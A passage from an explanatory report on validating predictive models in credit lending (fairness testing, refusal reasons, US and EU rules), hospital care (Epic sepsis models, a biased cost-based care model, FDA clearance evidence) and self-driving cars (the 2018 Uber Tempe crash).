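| Over 15% | 1,000 | 200 | 290 |
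| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 770 |

The model still puts the three bands in the right order, so its AUC may look fine. But there were 31% more defaults than it predicted, so the bank would set aside too little money for losses. The bank could recalibrate the model by raising the predicted probabilities, or build a new one if the ranking had also deteriorated.

Both kinds of test leave out applicants the bank refused, because it only has outcomes for people it lent to. If it used to refuse everyone with three missed payments, the new model's predictions for such people are guesses based on other borrowers. Some lenders buy credit-bureau records that show how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Others approve a small random sample of people they would normally refuse, which gives better evidence but costs money when those people default.

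### Comparison with a simpler model

Comparing a complex model with a simpler one shows what the bank gains from the complex one. Suppose a logistic regression and a more complex boosted-tree model each approve 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those approved by the first default, compared with 370 for the second. If each default costs $5,000, the complex model saves $150,000, though some of that saving may be due to chance in the test data. The bank can weigh the saving against the extra work of explaining, checking and monitoring the model.

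### Tests for unequal treatment

SR 26-2 does not mention discrimination, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. Leaving race out of the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can be such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

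A common test compares approval rates across racial groups. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Many lenders investigate if the ratio is below 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold from US employment law. For most loans other than mortgages, lenders aren't allowed to ask about an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the ratio less certain.

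A low ratio does not prove the model is unfair, since the groups' finances may differ. The team looks for the features behind the gap and trains alternative models that omit those features or rely on them less. If one alternative raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 and lowers the AUC only from 0.800 to 0.798, the lender would find it hard to justify keeping the original.

On 22 April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA (CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page). Under that test, a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Under the new wording, neutral criteria break the law only if they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group (National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate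 Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The bureau argues that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and does not mention effects. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently supported it (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

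A model can easily produce unequal results without anyone intending them, so the federal change removes one reason to test for them, but others remain. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises lenders to keep their testing programmes, partly because applicants may still try to sue under ECOA. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many state laws also cover unintended discrimination. Fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to enforcing such protections (Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026)).

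In July 2025, for example, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for unequal results. She also alleged that a fixed rule refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and that some refusal notices did not give the real reasons. No court ruled on the allegations. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes, keep written policies on their use and report to the attorney general's office.

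A college's default rate may well help to predict who repays, so using it could have improved the model's score on an accuracy test. SHAP values could have shown that the model used the rate. Earnest would have had to compare results across groups to learn that the rate harmed some more than others.

### Independent challenge and approval

SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be frank and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They might rebuild the model from its documentation, alter features that look suspicious and rerun it, or ask why the developers excluded certain loans. The agencies care more about how rigorous this review is than about which department does it.

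Banks generally validate a model before its first use. The agencies accept exceptions, such as when there is an urgent business need. In those cases, they advise the bank to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For the personal-loan model, this could mean capping the size of each loan until the reviewers have finished.

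The same principles apply when a bank buys a model, although the vendor may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still advise the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Methods such as permutation importance are useful in this case because they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Monitoring after approval

Loans take months or years to go bad, so a bank also watches for changes in its applicants. Many lenders use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each risk band with the share at the time of development:

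index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the shares in three bands were 60%, 30% and 10% at development and are now 40%, 35% and 25%, the index is 0.081 + 0.008 + 0.137, or about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. At 0.23, the bank should find out what has happened. Perhaps a new advertisement attracted riskier customers, and the model is handling them correctly. The index measures how much the distribution has shifted, not whether the predictions have become worse. To check the predictions, the bank has to wait for outcomes and compare predicted and actual defaults again.

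### Is voluntary guidance enough?

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The 2011 guidance was also formally voluntary, but the US Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

One argument for the looser approach is that experts are scarce. A bank that must revalidate every minor model each year may have too few of them left to check the model that approves its mortgages. The OCC had already moved in this direction in October 2025, when it told community banks that it would not give them negative feedback solely for how often or how widely they validated their models (ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025)). Flexible guidance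 also stays useful for longer, since guidance written in 2011 could not have recommended SHAP, which appeared in 2017. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new document, saying it makes room for responsible innovation.

The 2011 guidance was a response to failures before the 2008 financial crisis. American Banker recounts that banks relied on models that underestimated how likely losses were to occur together, and that too few independent people challenged those models. The argument against voluntary checks is that they are easiest to skip when a profitable product is waiting for approval, which is when the bank most needs a sceptic.

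The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or to "unsafe or unsound" practices. However, Legal 500 reports that the OCC and FDIC have since adopted a definition of that phrase that focuses on material financial risks. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. If a model wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers, the bank loses some interest, but those borrowers may have to go without a car or a university place. Managers have good reason to prevent the bank's own losses, so the voluntary approach is easier to defend for those losses than for harm to applicants, who depend more on consumer law.

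### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, a US lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach our minimum score" is too vague. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The official commentary on the regulation adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

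A lender can turn Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, into such reasons in four steps:

1. The software calculates each feature's contribution to the applicant's predicted risk.
2. It discards the features that lowered the risk.
3. It adds up the contributions of related features, such as several measures of late payment.
4. It ranks the totals and prints a prepared phrase for each of the largest, usually no more than four.

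The first step depends on the baseline. The loan formula from the first section gave a 40% risk to an applicant with debts of 50% of income, one missed payment and two years in the job, and the bank's limit was 30%. These are the features' contributions to that applicant's score for two invented comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Average debt | Average missed payments | Average years in job | Debt adds | Missed payment adds | Time in job adds |
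| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 35% | 0.4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Applicants only just approved | 48% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Debt is the main reason in the first comparison, and the missed payment in the second. The official commentary accepts both, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully put different reasons first. In a model with hundreds of features, the choice of comparison could decide which reasons appear on the notice at all. A comparison with people who were only just approved seems more useful to someone who wants to know why they fell short.

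Grouping features can also change the order. Suppose three measures of late payment add 2 percentage points of risk each and debt adds 4. Debt comes first when the software ranks the features separately, but late payments come first, with 6 points in total, when it groups them. The bank should set its groups in advance, or its staff could choose whichever grouping gives the more convenient reasons.

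The prepared phrases may also be wrong. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, and a lender may be tempted to pick the closest one. If a model penalised someone for frequent cash withdrawals, "insufficient income" would be a false reason, even though it sounds related. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains that the list is only illustrative. If the real reason is not listed, the lender has to change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in.

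Even an accurate reason may not tell the applicant how to get approved. The commentary lets a lender write "length of employment" without saying whether it was too long or too short. A lender that wants to give advice can add a counterfactual explanation.

### What happened to the bureau's circulars?

The CFPB issued two circulars on credit denials based on complex models. According to Krieg DeVault, a law firm, Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders using AI must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a denial. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the CFPB's sample forms. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it.

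The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). They were among 67 documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which contains no objection to their content. NCLC (2025) stresses that the statute, regulation and official interpretations did not change. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use.

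The bureau may have since returned to the subject. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that repeats the position of the withdrawn documents. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, and this one column is weak evidence that the bureau has reversed its policy against issuing guidance. A lender should find the circular itself before citing it.

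### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested whether explanation tools give lenders reliable information. Their 2022 study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, covered tools from seven companies and open-source methods. The researchers applied them to simple models, boosted trees and neural networks, all of which predicted credit-card default from credit-bureau records.

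To check a tool's reasons, the researchers changed the features it had named and measured how far the prediction moved. They then did the same with randomly chosen features and compared the results. Some tools reliably found features that mattered more than random ones, even in the complex models, but no tool was best at every task. The result supports using explanations in refusal notices, provided the lender tests its chosen tool on its own model.

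The researchers also looked at ways to reduce differences in approval rates between groups. Automated searches through many alternative models gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the older practice of dropping a few suspicious features.

The study tested whether the tools described the models correctly, but not whether refused applicants understood the reasons or later got credit.

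### What must European lenders explain?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment that rated her creditworthiness as too low.

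The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

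Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A lender that buys scores from a supplier should therefore make sure the supplier can explain them. The ruling already applies, although most of the EU's specific rules on AI in lending have yet to take effect.

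### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. It places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, which may be the bank itself:

| Subject | Main requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | Test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance |
| Data | Use training, tuning and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias |
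| Accuracy | Reach a level that suits the purpose, maintain it in use and state it in the instructions |
| Explanation for staff | Design the system so that the people using it can interpret its output |
| Explanation for applicants | Give a person harmed by a decision a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The lender that uses the system is responsible for the last duty. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe an explanation method. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve a model before release.

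Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which European law usually prevents companies from using. A new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets companies use such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The company must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

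Article 4a is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation also postpones the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

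Refused applicants may not be able to use the AI Act's right to an explanation until December 2027. The amendment does not postpone the chapter containing that right, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. In the meantime, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

Lenders also have a reason to release new models early. The high-risk rules will apply to a credit model that a lender puts into use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Banks regularly retrain their models on newer loans, so the rules could still apply if regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

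## How are medical models checked before they reach patients?

In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical models before companies may sell them, whereas banks mostly check their own lending models. The FDA doesn't review every model that hospitals use, and companies usually don't have to show that patients do better with their models. Two widely used models did well by their developers' own measures, but outside researchers later found serious faults in them.

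### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model meant to warn staff early. It was a logistic regression, like the loan formula in the first section. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and raised an alert when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

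Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran an external test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. These counts follow from the figures that Wong and colleagues published for an alert threshold of 6:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
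| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not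 wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model met Epic's specification but failed validation against the clinical criteria.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases, and its AUC could not have changed.

### Predictions that came too late

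Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a feature. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already recognised the problem. This is a form of leakage. To measure it, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the late predictions:

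| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors also ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so the alerts in the last row were about as good as picking patients at random. The model had less information about each patient at that stage, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. But a warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and a buyer who saw only the 0.87 could not have known how well the model performed then. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the health records reflect doctors' own suspicions.

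Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside Epic published such a test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population, though they can notice when there are too many alerts. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* mentions distribution shift as one possible cause, though even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward.

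### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version that is built from many small decision trees and that a hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

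The new version still raises many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

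All four systems were showing version 2's alerts to staff during the study, which makes the results harder to interpret. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced version 2, so this effect was probably small.

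### Silent trials

Before using a model in patient care, a hospital can test it in a silent trial, in which the model runs on data from current patients but the staff don't see its output. The model receives the same incomplete and delayed records as it would in real use, and it cannot affect anyone's care.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent trial of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals:

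1. The team matched the model's features to the hospitals' own records and trained it on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023.
2. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores where clinicians could not see them, and the team left the model unchanged.
3. The team then compared the scores with what had happened in 198,494 visits, using three common definitions of sepsis.

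| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The scores and the patients were the same in every row, so a supplier could raise the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 only by choosing another definition of sepsis. The mix of patients also affected the AUC. About two-thirds of them went home from the emergency department, and few of these had sepsis. Among those admitted to hospital, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. The AUC for all patients was probably higher partly because the model could tell very ill people from those well enough to go home, which doctors can do without a model.

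Another silent trial shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each stay. It was 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method is lenient partly because it ignores false alarms long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

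Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. A false alert could mute a correct one that came within those eight hours.

A silent trial cannot show whether staff would act on the alerts or patients would benefit. It also cannot reveal a flaw in the outcome the developers chose to predict, which was the problem with the second model.

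### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial models to choose patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

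The model was supposed to find the patients who needed the most care, but its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Insurers record costs for everyone, and sicker people usually cost more. The model did not use race as an input.

| | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
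| Chronic conditions at the score for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the model predicts cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an ordinary subgroup test. The third row shows that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs correctly was bound to underestimate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poorer patients' difficulty in reaching care and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

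Of the patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, 17.7% were Black. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% in the model that predicted chronic conditions. Fixing the bias therefore required changing what the model predicted, since predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. A later version that also predicted chronic conditions reduced the bias by 84%, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health-policy foundation.

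Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

Attributions would probably not have exposed this fault either. They would have listed past costs, diagnoses and medicines, which are sensible features for predicting cost. To find the fault, someone had to ask what the hospital wanted the score for, then compare the scores with a direct measure of health.

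### What the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates only software that the law defines as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several exclusions, including software for hospital administration and some software that supports clinical decisions. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a model just because it came with the records system.

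The evidence required for software that counts as a device depends on its risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale by comparing their intended use, technology and test results. The older product does not have to use AI. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 allows a comparison with a conventional device if the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

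This route spares a company from proving again that measuring a heart chamber is useful when ten approved programs already do it. But the older product may itself have little evidence behind it. Small losses could also add up. If reviewers accept each new program whose sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predecessor's, the fifth new program could be ten points below the original, even though each one met the standard.

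The draft guidance sets out what a manufacturer should submit. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, summarise its main expectations:

- measures such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUC
- studies of whether the device gives the same output when someone repeats the measurement
- separate results for subgroups
- a plan for monitoring performance after release, including what the manufacturer will do if it deteriorates

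The FDA wants evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different races, ethnic groups, sexes and ages similarly. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, since the cost model was equally accurate for both races but helped one of them less. The FDA's recommendations are still in draft, and manufacturers may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

### Changes after clearance

A manufacturer may want to retrain a model on data from newer patients, but the FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after release. Significant changes generally need a new submission. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the future changes and how the company will test them.

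For example, a company that makes a program for detecting fractures might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could require that sensitivity be at least 92% on each scanner and fall by no more than one percentage point in any age group. If the retrained model meets these limits, the company can release it without a new submission to the FDA. The company does have to make a new submission if it wants the program to detect tumours as well.

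The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. A good plan should also provide for new test images, because reusing the same ones every year would gradually turn them into a tuning set.

### Do cleared devices help patients?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

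| Evidence | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include deaths, strokes, readmissions and quality of life. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

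The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found them through registry links in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed any trial that a summary did not link to. They classified four of the 34 trials as retrospective. A device without a trial is not necessarily harmful, and the FDA may still have seen evidence for it, because manufacturers submit test results that they never publish. Even if the search missed nine trials out of ten, fewer than 3% of the devices would have been tested on patient outcomes.

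Recalls give some indication of how often devices go wrong. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied whether devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, using a sample of 950 devices. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, that study found that 6% of the devices had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) reports a similar rate, with 43 of 903 devices recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation.

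Early recalls suggest that some of these faults could have been found before release. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies missing information on clinical studies as one of the factors most strongly associated with recall. This does not prove that more studies would have prevented the recalls, since a company that skips them may be careless in other ways. A recall may also concern a minor software error that harmed nobody, and a model like the first Epic version can perform badly for years without being recalled.

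### Should every device need an outcome trial?

The main argument against requiring outcome trials is that they are slow and large. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die and an alert would reduce this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs this many sepsis patients in each of two groups:

n = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91] / (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500

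That makes 27,000 sepsis patients. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, about 3.3% of visits involved sepsis, so the trial would have to cover roughly 800,000 visits. By the time it finished, the supplier might have replaced the model, as Epic did after four years. If the alert works, patients in other hospitals would have gone without it during the trial. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

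But the delay harms patients only if the alert would get them treated sooner, which nobody knows without a trial. Measuring accuracy is a poor substitute, because staff may ignore a correct alert or follow a wrong one, like the clinicians whose diagnoses got worse when they saw a biased model. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that companies have little reason to run such trials voluntarily, because investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit.

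A sensible compromise is to match the evidence to what the program does. If it only measures the size of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough. A program that influences who gets treated, and when, needs evidence of how it affects patients. Gathering that evidence does not have to delay every release. After a silent trial, a hospital group could turn the alerts on at some randomly chosen hospitals, leave them silent at the others, and compare the results before turning the alerts on everywhere.

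### Explanations in clearance and at the bedside

In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to be transparent. Yoo and Bailey describe transparency as giving users information about a device's design and performance that they can understand and act on. This is broader than explaining single predictions. For example, a radiologist who knows that nobody tested a program on children can avoid a mistake that a heatmap might not reveal.

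Explanations also affect whether the FDA reviews some software at all. Decision-support software can fall outside the agency's authority if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. This makes sense for a program that cites a guideline and the two test results that triggered the recommendation. It is harder to justify for a complex model that provides a list of SHAP values, because the list may not reflect how the model reached its answer and the doctor may have no time to check it. Heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model's errors, so being able to see a model's reasons is weak evidence that a doctor will catch its mistakes.

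Users may also be unable to inspect a model that is simple in form. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, so anyone with its weights could have seen how much an antibiotic order added to the score. But the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had to use the timing of its predictions to infer that it depended on doctors' decisions.

At the bedside, an explanation is most useful when staff can check it quickly. If the main reason for an alert is very low blood pressure, a nurse can measure it again and may find that someone typed the first reading incorrectly. If the main reason is that a colleague has just ordered antibiotics, the alert has probably come too late to help.

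## How are self-driving cars and aircraft systems checked?

A self-driving car acts on its predictions within a second or two, often with nobody at the wheel. This leaves little chance for a person to catch a mistake, as a loan officer can by questioning a model's prediction or a nurse can by rechecking a blood pressure. The car's developers therefore need strong evidence of safety before release, and test drives alone can't provide enough.

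### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

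| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
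| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. A program needs at least two positions to detect sideways movement, and each reclassification left the software with one. It then predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

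Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. It then waited another second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

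The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's braking avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

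### What scenario testing would have exposed

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had gone well, the rule of three would only have put the failure rate below about one in 17,000 trips. Operators could also step in, so the trips tested the software and the operator together.

In a scenario test, the team stages a particular situation and checks what the system does. Uber already had motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, which it used to train its operators on a closed track. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Testing the software against a dummy with a bicycle would probably have revealed the fault.

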